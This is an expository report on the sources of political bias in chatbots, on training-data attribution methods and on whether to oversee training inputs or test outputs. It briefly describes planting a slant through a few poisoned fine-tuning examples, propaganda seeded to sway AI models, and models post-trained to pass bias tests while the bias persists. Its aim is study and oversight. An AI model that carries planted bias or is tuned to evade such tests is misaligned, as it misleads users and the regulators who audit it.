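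Toxicity is easier to recognise than a political lean or a subtle stereotype, and these models were tiny and trained on little text, so this evidence alone does not justify adding abuse to a corpus. But a regulator who ordered developers to remove every offensive page could make the finished chatbot harder to correct, even if the base model looked better in an inspection. The extra toxicity would still be a problem in base models that anyone can download, because users might skip the correction.

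### How both stages contribute

A formula that Christian and colleagues take from the theory of preference training shows how the two stages combine. If training works perfectly, it changes the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ from $\pi_0$ to

$$\pi_1(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $r$ is the score of the answer, $\beta$ is larger when the penalty for straying from the earlier model is weaker, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers A and B, dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

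$$\log\frac{\pi_1(A\mid x)}{\pi_1(B\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_0(A\mid x)}{\pi_0(B\mid x)}+\beta\,[r(x,A)-r(x,B)]$$

The new log-odds are the old ones plus a term that depends on the difference between the scorer's ratings of the two answers. If the scorer rates both answers equally, the model's earlier preference between them stays the same. This is consistent with the small changes that Bhatia and colleagues found when the preferred and rejected answers took similar positions. If the scorer rates balanced answers much higher, it can make partisan ones rare, but it does not reduce their probability to zero.

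In real training, the two terms are not independent. The scorer may have inherited preferences from pretraining, and Itzhak and colleagues showed that the same instructions can push two base models in different directions. So there may be no correct way to divide a chatbot's bias between the two stages. Most plausibly, pretraining supplies a model's associations and the voices it can imitate, and post-training strongly influences which of them appear in its answers. Post-training can also teach new preferences, as when Olmo 3 learned to favour the number 42.

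An inspector who examined only the pretraining corpus would therefore miss much of what shapes a chatbot's answers. People carry out post-training largely through data, including example dialogues and ratings, although the title *It's the Humans, Not the Data* suggests that overseeing data is the wrong approach. Post-training texts can be more one-sided than the pretraining corpus, as Ceron and colleagues' counts showed for Olmo 3. They are also much easier to inspect because there are far fewer of them. One Olmo 3 model has 2.15 million dialogues, whereas its developers drew their web text from billions of documents.

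Even a complete copy of the training texts would not show how they affect a model, because the effect also depends on the training method. When Bhatia and colleagues trained a small Llama model on pairs that favoured supportive answers about immigration, one common method of preference training raised the share of such answers by 53 percentage points. Another method, with a penalty that kept the model close to its earlier behaviour, left the share unchanged.

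## Can a model's answer be traced back to the texts that caused it?

Attribution means identifying the training texts that led a model to give a particular answer. People also use "tracing" for two easier tasks: searching the corpus for passages that match the answer, and citing documents that the chatbot looked up. Both can produce useful evidence, but a matching passage may not have caused the answer, and a search for matches can miss texts that influenced the answer without sharing any of its phrases.

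### Matches and citations

OLMoTrace, a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training texts. It searches all the training texts of an OLMo 2 model, 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, in about 4.5 seconds per answer (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). It is fast because it uses an index that lists every position in the corpus in dictionary order, according to the text that follows it. To find the longest match for the words starting at a given point in the answer, the software looks up where those words would fall in the index. The best match must be one of the two neighbouring entries, just as the dictionary words that share the most opening letters with "carbon" are right next to it. The software repeats this for every point in the answer, keeps the longest and rarest matches, and shows up to ten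 documents for each.

In one example, OLMo generated the claim that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace found web pages with the same wording, so a reader could open one and judge whether to trust it. However, Liu and colleagues warn against treating these pages as causes of the answer. Thousands of other pages may give the same fact in different words, and the model may have learned just as much from them.

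Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables in code causes OLMoTrace to break longer passages into short fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranks first. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace also joins overlapping matches into one highlighted passage, which can mislead readers because the full passage may not appear anywhere in the corpus.

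Searching the training texts for matching phrases seems particularly weak at explaining judgements. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements that an OLMo 2 model made in several languages, and found little word-for-word overlap with the training texts. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The last figure may be low only because the decision is probably just a word or two long. But the low overall overlap suggests that matching would rarely reveal why a model took one side.

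Citations point to documents that the chatbot looked up, and an investigator can easily test the effect of such a document by leaving it out of the prompt and asking again. Citations don't identify the training texts that shaped how the model interpreted the document. Some links under an answer lead to pages that the model may never have received. For example, Liu and colleagues mention a feature of Google's Gemini app that highlights parts of an answer and shows similar search results.

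### Retraining without a text

A text's causal influence on an answer is how much the answer would change if the developer retrained the model without that text and kept everything else the same. Measuring this directly for all 3.15 billion web documents in the final Dolma 3 sample would take one training run per document. Researchers therefore estimate it with an influence function, a formula from 1970s statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017.

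Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, derive the formula by changing a text's weight slightly instead of removing the text. Suppose that training on $n$ texts finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that make the average loss as low as possible. Now give one text, $z$, a small extra weight $\varepsilon$:

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)\right]$$

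Every text starts with a weight of $1/n$, so setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$ removes $z$. At the lowest point the slope must be zero. If the parameters shift by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the slope of the average loss changes by about $H\Delta\theta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the second derivatives of the average loss. This change has to cancel the slope that the extra weight adds:

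$$H\,\Delta\theta+\varepsilon\nabla L(z)\approx 0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\Delta\theta\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

Setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$, and multiplying the shift by the sensitivity of the output to the parameters, gives the influence function:

$$\Delta f\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $f$ is the quantity to be explained, such as the probability that the model approves of a policy. The gradient $\nabla f$ gives how much $f$ changes with a small change in each parameter, and $\nabla L(z)$ gives the same for the model's loss on the text $z$. The inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$, accounts for the rest of the corpus. It makes the parameter shift large in directions that the other texts hardly constrain, and small in directions where a shift would make the model fit many of them worse. If $\Delta f$ is positive, removing the text would raise $f$, so the text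 was lowering it.

The formula works for a model with a single parameter. Let $p$ be the probability of an approving word after "The carbon tax is a", and suppose each of $n$ texts completes the phrase once. Then $H$ is $1/[p(1-p)]$, the gradient for a disapproving text is $1/(1-p)$, and $\nabla f$ is 1 because $f$ is $p$. The formula predicts that removing one disapproving text raises $p$ by $p/n$. Counting the remaining texts gives an increase of $p/(n-1)$, which is almost the same when $n$ is large.

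### One text in a million

Take the earlier two-source example again, in which source A (90% of the relevant text, 70% of it approving) and source B (10% of the text, 20% of it approving) gave the model a 65% probability of approving of a policy. Suppose that the two sources together contain a million texts, 100,000 of them from B. Removing one disapproving text raises approval by 0.000065 percentage points, and removing one approving text lowers it by 0.000035. Because 80% of B's texts disapprove, removing a text from B raises approval on average by

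$$0.8\times0.000065-0.2\times0.000035=0.000045$$

or about 0.00005 percentage points. Removing all of B raises it by 5 points.

Nobody could confirm the smaller change by retraining, because even repeating an identical stretch of training gives slightly different results, as Nadkarni and colleagues found. A ranking of single texts could also lead the investigator to the wrong source. The disapproving texts lower approval most, and A has 270,000 of them while B has 80,000. About 77% of the texts at the top of the ranking would therefore come from A, even though removing all of A would reduce approval to 20%. B pushes the model towards disapproval because of the proportion of its texts that disapprove, which a ranking of single texts doesn't measure.

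A bias on a widely discussed subject therefore usually comes from a group of texts. Adding up the influences of the individual texts can give a badly wrong estimate of the group's influence. For B, the sum is 100,000 × 0.000045, or 4.5 points instead of 5. In the example's second language, where B supplies 80% of the relevant text, the sum is 8 points, but removing B changes the answer by 40. The sum is too low because it ignores the weight that the remaining texts gain as others are removed. The error is thus largest where one source dominates, which is where a regulator would most want a reliable figure.

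### How well does group attribution work?

Near-copies cause a similar error. If two articles are almost identical, removing either one changes little because the other remains, so adding the two small effects misses the larger effect of removing both. Heo and colleagues correct for such overlap with a second term:

$$\Delta f(S)\approx\frac{1}{n}\nabla f^{\top}u_S+\frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_S^{\top}H_f\,u_S,\qquad u_S=\sum_{z\in S}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

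The first term is the ordinary sum over the group $S$. The second term uses $H_f$, the second derivatives of the output, to account for texts that shift the output in similar or opposite directions.

The researchers compared these estimates with actual retraining on six combinations of a dataset and a small model, using groups of similar examples. The correction improved the rank correlation between the two in every case, by up to 0.67. (A rank correlation is 1 if two methods put the groups in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.) The models classified images or predicted numbers, and none was a language model. The correction improves the estimate of how the output responds to a shift in the parameters, but not the estimate of the shift itself, so it might not fix the error in the two-source example.

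Heo and colleagues also used the method to choose training examples for a language model, rather than to explain its answers. For each of seven tasks, they selected 5% of about 270,000 example dialogues to train Llama 3.1 8B. The average score was 66.9 with examples chosen by the corrected method and 63.0 with randomly chosen ones. Ordinary influence did worse than random choice, at 57.3. They had found the reason in smaller models, where ordinary influence kept selecting examples that resembled one another.

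*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether removing an influential group of training sentences changes a language model. The researchers trained five models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they ranked the sentences by their estimated influence on the model's preference for correct grammar. They set aside the sentences that contained the pattern, removed the 60,000 most influential of the others, and retrained the model from scratch.

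Removing the sentences selected for a pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and with similarly common words. The extra loss appeared for every pattern in all five models and ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Accuracy on other patterns fell by a median of only 0.3 points.

Dai and colleagues also removed the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test questions, and this did less damage. So the sentences a word search would find were not the ones the model depended on most. Removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern itself also did less damage in the five cases where there were enough of them. A stereotype may also depend on many sentences that never state it, but nobody has run this experiment on a social bias. The models tested were also only about a hundredth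 of the size of the smaller Olmo 3 model.

An investigator who already suspects a particular group of texts, such as articles from state media, can retrain part of the model without them, as in the experiments with pronouns. This is simpler than using any of these estimates. Attribution is more useful when nobody knows which texts to suspect.

### From the formula to a real model

For a model with 7 billion parameters, $H$ would have 49 quintillion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. The crudest solution leaves out $H$ and compares the two gradients directly. A more accurate one, K-FAC, approximates each layer's part of $H$ as a product of two much smaller matrices. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grosse and others first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, using a refined version of K-FAC. They found that the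 influential texts resembled the query more in wording than in meaning. The connections seemed to become more abstract in larger models.

The derivation also assumes that training ended at the lowest point of the loss. Developers usually stop earlier, and the loss of a neural network has many dips and ridges. Dai and colleagues therefore interpret an influence score as the trained model's response to giving a text slightly more weight. The score doesn't directly predict what retraining without the text would do.

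The order of the texts also complicates tracing, because what a model learns last influences it most. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, distinguishes two kinds of attribution method. One estimates what a text would contribute if the developer shuffled the corpus and trained again, which is what someone would need to know when deciding whether a source belongs in future corpora. The other keeps the actual order and estimates how much the text contributed to this particular model, which is what someone would need to know when investigating a complaint about one chatbot.

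Methods that keep the actual order follow the training run step by step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, looked for the sources of their errors. For the true values, they repeated training runs with one example missing from a single step. The largest correctable error came from the training algorithm. Existing formulas assume that each step simply follows the current gradient, but developers usually train with AdamW, which also uses averages of earlier gradients and scales the step separately for each parameter. The researchers derived a formula that accounts for this. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and true influence:

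| Model | Learning rate | Older formula | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The estimates were worse with a higher learning rate (larger training steps) and with a longer run after the text had appeared, because small errors accumulate from step to step. Texts from early in a long pretraining run are therefore probably the hardest to trace.

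The best recent attribution scores come from tests on very little text. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.845 for GPT-2, based on 50 passages from a training set of 512, each 128 tokens long. Its software can also run attribution on a model with 110 billion parameters using only four high-end graphics processors, but that demonstration scored only about 262,000 tokens of training text, and Olmo 3's pretraining corpus is more than 20 million times as large.

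### Do the top-ranked texts contain the cause?

An investigator will usually read only the first few texts in a ranking, so it matters which texts those are. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or supported a fact, and once without them. They kept only the questions that the first model answered correctly and the second did not, so they could be fairly sure that the missing sentences had made the difference. They then checked how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential were among those they had removed.

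With the best method, the figure was up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for sentences such as "The boy hurt himself". It was up to 51% for two other patterns and at most 35% for facts. All of these results are far better than chance, since the methods had to choose from about five million sentences. But an ordinary keyword search found the "hurt himself" pattern every time, so a method based on causes doesn't always beat it.

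In the tests on facts, for a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences ranked in the top ten mentioned only one of the two relevant names, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Some of the sentences with only one name may have influenced the model, because a model can get a fact right partly by learning that "Paris" is a common answer. Others seem to have ranked highly because of a flaw in the method. About 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which score highly because the researchers adjusted for the size of each text's gradient, and this gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to "unwarranted blame", or to the removal of harmless texts.

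Different methods also tend to attribute a model's answer to different texts. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. The methods variously used gradients, the model's internal numbers, a separate model's measure of similar meaning, or only shared words. The paper tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same type. The rankings from gradients and from similar meaning were almost unrelated.

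The methods may disagree because they measure different things, so this result doesn't prove that all of them are wrong. But it makes it hard to base a penalty on any one of them. Schoenegger and Roth point out that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports their claim. Their study covered models with at most 8 billion parameters and only the texts from a final stage of training, where attribution should be easier than in pretraining.

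### Tracing a concept or a style

Part of the problem is that the usual formula explains one particular string of words. A model's answer about immigration contains facts, names and turns of phrase as well as an attitude, and the most influential texts may account for any of these. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the output $f$ with the strength of a concept inside the model. It represents the concept as a direction in the model's internal numbers, as Tam did for party affiliation.

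In one example, a model trained partly on extreme opinions answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training texts on legal terms, tax relief and food. Tracing the concept "evil" instead led to texts on oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues checked the rankings by retraining. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mixtures of harmless examples and bad ones, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code, and used another model to rate how "evil" the answers were. Removing the examples the methods ranked highest lowered the rating substantially, and tracing the concept worked better than ordinary influence functions in every setting. Training only on the top-ranked examples of insecure code raised the rating to about ten times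 what training on the full mixture produced.

They also tested a shortcut that leaves out the gradients and measures only how strongly each training text activates the concept. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions. It worked well when the bad examples resembled the behaviour in question, but sometimes failed completely when the connection was indirect, as when mistakes in arithmetic made a model more "evil". On a real collection of conversations, a model trained on the 5% that the shortcut rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on the full set, and its "evil" rating fell from 2.3 to 0.8 out of 100. The rating was already so low that this is little evidence of how the shortcut would handle serious biases.

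An investigator could in principle trace a partisan direction in the same way. The result would depend on how well the direction captured partisanship, and steering with Tam's direction was imprecise.

Style is harder to trace to individual texts than a fact is. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) start with a text the model has written. They train one copy of the model to make that text slightly more likely and another to make it slightly less likely. They treat the training texts that the two copies predict most differently as the most influential.

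To test the ranking, the researchers trained the original model for one more step on the top-ranked passages and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. In a model of Wikipedia abstracts, the top passage alone changed it by 134%, while the top 20 together changed it by only 77%. In a model of literary books, the change grew from 98% with one passage to 471% with 20. The two training corpora differ greatly in size, so only the trends are comparable, but these trends fit the researchers' explanation that a style comes from many passages. The researchers confirmed the literary results by retraining without the top-ranked passages, although only for four generated texts. A political slant probably comes from many passages too, more like a style than a fact.

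### Where attribution succeeds

Attribution works best when only a few texts are responsible for an answer. The clearest case is a memorised passage, because a search can find the documents that contain the same words. If an open model repeated one of the scripted phrases from Chinese state media, OLMoTrace could show within seconds where the phrase occurs in the training corpus. That would be good evidence that the model had learned the phrase from those pages, but it would not establish that the phrase had changed the opinions the model expresses.

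Rare facts are also promising candidates for tracing. If only four pages give a minor politician's birthplace, each supplies a quarter of the evidence, and removing one that is wrong could change the answer. The single Wikipedia passage changed an output's probability by 134%. Text found by a keyword search changed it by 159%, so keyword search, which needs less computation, may be enough when the answer and its source use the same words.

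Tracing may be most practical for finding faulty examples in post-training, which has far fewer texts to score and is followed by little further training in which errors can accumulate. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that influence functions could detect preference judgements biased towards long or flattering answers. The method worked best when the researchers measured influence on carefully chosen answers, such as concise ones, so an investigator needs some idea of the bias beforehand.

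*f-INE* (2025) describes a test closer to political bias. The researchers added 50 examples with subtly hostile answers about a target such as Joe Biden to a clean set of instructions, which made a model's answers about the target more negative. Someone who wanted to plant a bias might well do it this way. Because a small, identifiable group of texts causes the slant, attribution is much more likely to expose such an attempt than to explain a lean that comes from millions of ordinary web pages.

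### What an investigator would need

The computing time depends on how many texts the investigator has to score. At the speed that Kowal and colleagues measured, ordinary influence functions would take about 116 years to score the 3.15 billion web documents in Dolma 3 for a single query. The shortcut would take almost six years. Many machines could share the work, and an investigator could first narrow the search to documents on the right subject. Sindlinger and colleagues took a random sample to reduce the computation, even though their whole corpus had only 5.6 billion tokens. Their experiments still used 1,730 hours of processor time. Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate which kinds of text influence a model, but it can easily miss a single influential document.

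Access may be a greater obstacle than cost, since the formula requires the training texts and the model's parameters. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an outsider who lacks the parameters can use a stand-in model trained on the same texts. This worked reasonably well if the stand-in had the same general architecture, even at a different size. It failed with the wrong architecture, even when the outsider could query the original model and train the stand-in to imitate it. An outsider could probably guess the general architecture correctly, since nearly all large language models are transformers.

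Zhang and colleagues also got informative scores from untrained models, which could save a great deal of money. The result also suggests that the scores partly measure how similar two texts are, because an untrained model has learned nothing from either.

Outsiders have no comparable substitute for the training texts. Zhang and colleagues assume that an outsider has all of them, because attribution divides responsibility for an answer among known texts. Most commercial developers keep their training texts secret, so at present only they can trace their chatbots' answers to the texts that caused them.

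Even a developer with complete access can rank only the texts in the corpus. If a chatbot leans one way because a large group of newspapers blocked its crawler, the ranking will not include their articles. The formula can help if someone already suspects the gap. Heo and colleagues show that reversing the sign of the first term estimates the effect of adding texts, so a developer could obtain some of the missing articles and estimate how much they would change the answer.

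## Is overseeing the inputs a better remedy for bias than tracing the outputs?

If millions of web pages give a chatbot its political lean, identifying the ten most influential ones will do little to change it. Changing the mix might. This is the core of the case for input oversight, and the full argument has four premises:

1. Most biases come from so many texts that no single one is to blame.
2. Some biases come from missing texts, which leave nothing to trace.
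3. One correction before training affects every answer the model later gives.
4. An inspector can judge a mix before the model harms anyone.

If all four hold, a developer or regulator who wants less bias should work on the training mix before trying to trace answers.

### Where the argument comes from

No single work makes the whole argument. Waight and colleagues provide the best evidence that many texts are responsible for the bias, and also discuss what censorship removes. The idea of acting before training comes mainly from two papers on governing data: Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur's *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (2024) and Gupta, Walker and colleagues' *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024). Ceron and colleagues want developers to document the mix, but don't ask developers to balance it.

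Neither of the governance papers is mainly about bias. Hausenloy and colleagues want to keep models from acquiring dangerous capabilities, such as designing biological weapons. They mention bias as a present-day problem on which governments could try out the paper's methods. Gupta and colleagues are concerned with private data, classified documents and images of child abuse. The right amount of such material in a corpus is usually none, but nobody thinks a corpus should exclude all writing about immigration. A regulator concerned with bias has to decide how much of each kind of text to include, which is much harder than deciding what to ban.

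Of the five measures that Hausenloy and colleagues recommend, only mandatory filtering and mandatory reporting apply well to bias. Mandatory reporting would require large developers to tell a government auditor the size, sources and composition of their datasets and how they had filtered them. A third measure is the canary token, a unique code that publishers put in dangerous documents so that developers can find and exclude them. A government that wants chatbots to repeat its propaganda is unlikely to label it for removal. Better security for datasets and identity checks on their buyers are also mostly irrelevant, because ordinary bias doesn't depend on theft or malicious buyers.

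### Too many texts to blame, or none

The scripted Chinese news in CulturaX is an example of a bias with many sources. It matched 3.1 million documents, and removing any one of them would have no measurable effect.

Kasy (2025) makes a related point about data protection law in *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*. Suppose a health insurer learns to predict a disease from publicly available information about people. To do this, it could collect medical records with a technique that hides whether any particular patient took part. Each patient could then share a record without personal risk, and the insurer could still learn the pattern and refuse everyone who fits it. Kasy therefore calls individual data rights "toothless" against such harms. By the same reasoning, a successful legal claim to remove one slanted article from a corpus would leave the slant in place.

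But a large number of texts also makes it hard to oversee the inputs. Waight and colleagues could recognise scripted news on unrelated websites because they already had a collection of it to compare with, whereas an inspector has no such collection of sentences that associate nurses with women.

Tracing also has an advantage when a few people have planted the texts. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, quotes McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, on propaganda outlets that imitate legitimate media, often mainly to get false claims into AI models. Such a campaign may involve thousands of pages, but if they come from one network, tracing a few false answers could expose it.

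A stronger argument against relying on attribution is that a ranking of influential texts won't include articles that a censor deleted. Waight and colleagues point out that a government can flood the web with its own message while censoring its critics. Money adds to the imbalance, because state outlets often let anyone read their articles for free, while independent newspapers have lost income and some, such as the New York Times, are suing to keep AI companies from using their work without payment. A developer with no political aim can therefore end up with too much state media.

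Reading the corpus won't reveal that article either. To notice a gap, an inspector has to compare the corpus with something outside it, such as a list of a country's newspapers or the number of people who speak a language, and there is no list of the articles that journalists were too frightened to write.

A text can also be in the training data but be outnumbered by others. Washington (2025), in *Fragile Foundations*, describes a researcher who asks about unemployment policy and gets an outdated version of the law, because more pages discuss the old version than the new one. Tracing the output would lead to pages that were accurate when they were written. Giving recent legal texts more weight would be a better remedy, and it would help with other laws too.

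### One correction, many answers

An investigator who traces answers has to repeat much of the work for each new complaint, whereas a developer can change the mix once for all users, including those who would never have noticed the bias. Gupta and colleagues add that careful selection comes before the developer has spent anything on computing. Correcting the bias later can be harder, since Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers can't easily remove the influence of particular texts from a finished model without making the model worse.

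However, a mistaken correction to the inputs also affects every answer, so it does much more damage than an error in tracing one answer. Every developer who used C4, for example, inherited the effects of the word list that had removed so much African American Language from it.

Removing offensive text can also defeat its own purpose. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a model may need to learn from racist writing to recognise and counter racism. The experiment with 4chan text supports this, at least for small models, which were easier to correct afterwards when their pretraining included some toxic text.

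Later training may also undo the correction. Qwen's preference for China appeared clearly only after post-training, so input oversight has to include the example dialogues and preference judgements.

Finally, a new pretraining mix doesn't change the model already in use. It helps users only when the next model is ready, whereas a company can change an instruction to its chatbot within hours.

### Can anyone judge a mix in advance?

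Some problems are easy to predict from the mix before training. If a filter removes everything except English, the model will probably be poor at Swahili.

Political lean is harder to judge, because people don't always agree on what a document supports. Ceron and colleagues had two people label 200 documents as supporting, opposing or neutral on eight policy issues. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

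$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels on which the two people agreed and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. The average kappa was 0.655, with 0.887 for environmental protection and only 0.483 for restrictive financial policy. This is respectable agreement for such a subjective task, but two inspectors could still reach different conclusions about the same corpus.

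Automatic classifiers can apply one standard to millions of documents, but their errors may favour one side. Suppose a regulator required equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents, as counted by the classifiers that Ceron and colleagues used. In a test on news articles, these classifiers recognised 59% of the left-leaning documents and 75% of the right-leaning ones. If they missed documents at the same rates in a real corpus, a developer who obeyed the rule exactly would still have about 1.27 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one (0.75/0.59). In a test on documents from a training corpus, the rates were 81% and 89%, which gives a ratio of 1.10. Both calculations ignore documents that the classifiers wrongly counted as left or right.

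Even a perfect count of what the training texts contain would not reveal every bias a model might develop. Gupta and colleagues distinguish retrieval, in which a model repeats something it was given, from derivation, in which it combines pieces into something new. In their example of derivation, a system given introductory physics and chemistry textbooks works out how to build a toy rocket. An inspector can search for rocket instructions but would have no reason to object to either textbook. Prejudices can arise in a similar way, as when models developed preferences among fictional social groups created by researchers. Counting words in Olmo 3's post-training texts also suggested the wrong direction for the change in its gender bias.

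Hausenloy and colleagues accept that some behaviour may have no clear source in particular training texts, though they consider data a crucial point of control. An inspector can probably predict the effects of a large gap or an obvious excess in the training mix. To predict a subtle bias, the developer would have to train a trial model on the mix and test its answers, so the decisive evidence would come from testing outputs.

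### What tracing does better

Many people want attribution for reasons other than reducing bias. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on writers who want credit or payment and users who want to avoid plagiarism. About a quarter of requests to ChatGPT are for help with writing, and users cannot reliably tell whether the result repeats someone else's original work. Users bear most of this risk. Microsoft, for example, rejects responsibility in its Copilot terms for any copyright infringement users commit with the output, although it offers to cover business customers' legal costs.

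Payment may not require tracing. A developer can buy a blanket licence from a publisher and pay the same amount however often the model uses each article. Credit is different, because an academic who wants citations gains nothing from a payment to a journal. Wührl and colleagues therefore expect novelists and scientists to need different arrangements, and propose that groups of creators, users and companies negotiate them.

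It is also unclear what meaningful credit would look like. In a 2024 blog post, Weinberg imagines a developer who publishes a file listing all 3 billion or so sources of a model. The file credits everyone, but it doesn't tell a poet whether her work influenced the model's poems. Open-source software already has this problem, and Weinberg mentions one attribution document of 15,385 pages. To shorten such a list to the sources that mattered for one answer, the developer would need attribution methods, which are still unreliable for large models.

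Liability can be simpler to establish, because a claimant often needs to show only that the model reproduced a particular work. In a dispute over song lyrics with GEMA, a German association of composers, lyricists and music publishers, OpenAI argued unsuccessfully that users were responsible for any infringement their prompts caused. Wührl and colleagues warn that resemblance doesn't prove the model relied on the original. Still, a longer matching passage is less likely to be a coincidence.

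Tracing is also more useful to a person with an individual complaint. Suppose a chatbot falsely states that a named doctor has lost her licence. A better overall mix of texts would not help her, because the problem isn't that the corpus contains too many texts of some kind. She needs the company to stop the false answer and to tell her whether it came from a web page that will go on misleading people. There may be no such page because, as Washington explains, models can fill gaps in what they have learned with arbitrary associations.

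The easiest faults to trace are those with one odd source. In May 2024, Google's AI search suggested cooking pizza with glue, and a journalist traced the suggestion to a single Reddit post from more than a decade earlier. An inspector reading a summary of the training mix would have been unlikely to think of looking for it. But the case is weak evidence about tracing an answer through a model's parameters, because AI search can look up web pages and probably retrieved this post.

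These are good reasons to develop attribution, but few of them concern systematic bias. Tracing also depends on a form of oversight of the inputs. Wührl and colleagues point out that nobody can identify the texts behind an answer until the developer reveals which datasets it used.

### Payment and consent also change the mix

Rules meant to protect writers can also affect bias. Washington recommends consent, credit and compensation, three principles that scholars originally developed to protect the cultural heritage of Indigenous peoples. Consent lets people withdraw their texts, and compensation makes some texts more expensive than others, so both change what a model learns from.

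Suppose, with invented numbers, that independent outlets have published 60% of the articles about a government and state outlets the other 40%. Half of the independent articles then drop out because their publishers refuse permission or charge too much, while the state articles remain free. The state outlets' share of the remaining text rises to 40/70, or 57%, even though nobody has added any propaganda. Crawler opt-outs can have the same effect.

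This does not justify taking independent journalism without permission. Wührl and colleagues warn that people will contribute fewer good texts if they have no incentive, which would also make future corpora worse. Payment could improve the mix if it brought in newspapers that now block crawlers. Wührl and colleagues cite a count of at least 26 licensing deals, but the benefit depends on which publishers get them, and small outlets have less bargaining power than large ones. Governments that make rules on payment and consent should therefore check which kinds of text those rules will add to the mix or remove from it.

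### Testing the answers instead

An output test measures the harm itself. The preface to Washington's report mentions a chatbot from Austria's employment agency that steered women towards cooking or nursing and men towards IT. To detect this, a tester could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the advice. Whether the bias came from old job advertisements, post-training or a document the chatbot looked up, the applicants get worse advice and the agency has to fix it.

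Testing also works when a company keeps its data secret. Waight and colleagues could not inspect the training texts of GPT-4o or Claude, but they could ask the models questions in two languages. Earlier studies they cite had also found that models tend to favour a country more when people ask in its language.

A test of one suspected bias can be fairly small. Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $d$ between two languages at the usual 5% significance level. If roughly half of the answers favour the government, the number needed in each language is about

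$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2\times 0.5\times 0.5}{d^2}$$

This gives 392 answers in each language for a gap of 10 percentage points, and 98 for a gap of 20. The questions have to vary, because we can learn little about other questions from 392 answers to the same one. A student could collect this many answers in an afternoon. At the speed measured earlier, ordinary influence functions would take more than a century to score the web documents in Dolma 3 for a single answer.

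It is hard to know what to test, and tests miss bias on any topic they leave out. Searching for 10-point gaps between English and 50 other languages on 100 topics would require about two million answers, and a person or program would have to rate each one. Even if the model had no bias, 5% of the 5,000 comparisons, or about 250, would appear to show a gap by chance. Stricter statistical tests can reduce these false alarms but require even more answers.

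Some languages are also harder to test. Waight and colleagues could not include Arabic or Spanish in their comparison of countries because speakers of those languages are spread over many countries. Comparing two languages also misses any slant that appears in both, and direct questions about a social group can miss a prejudice that a model shows only in response to the group's dialect.

Companies may also learn to pass the tests. Waight and colleagues warn that extensive post-training could remove the difference between languages while leaving the influence of state media in place. Secret questions that change regularly would make this harder, but a company could still suppress the bias on topics it expects regulators to check.

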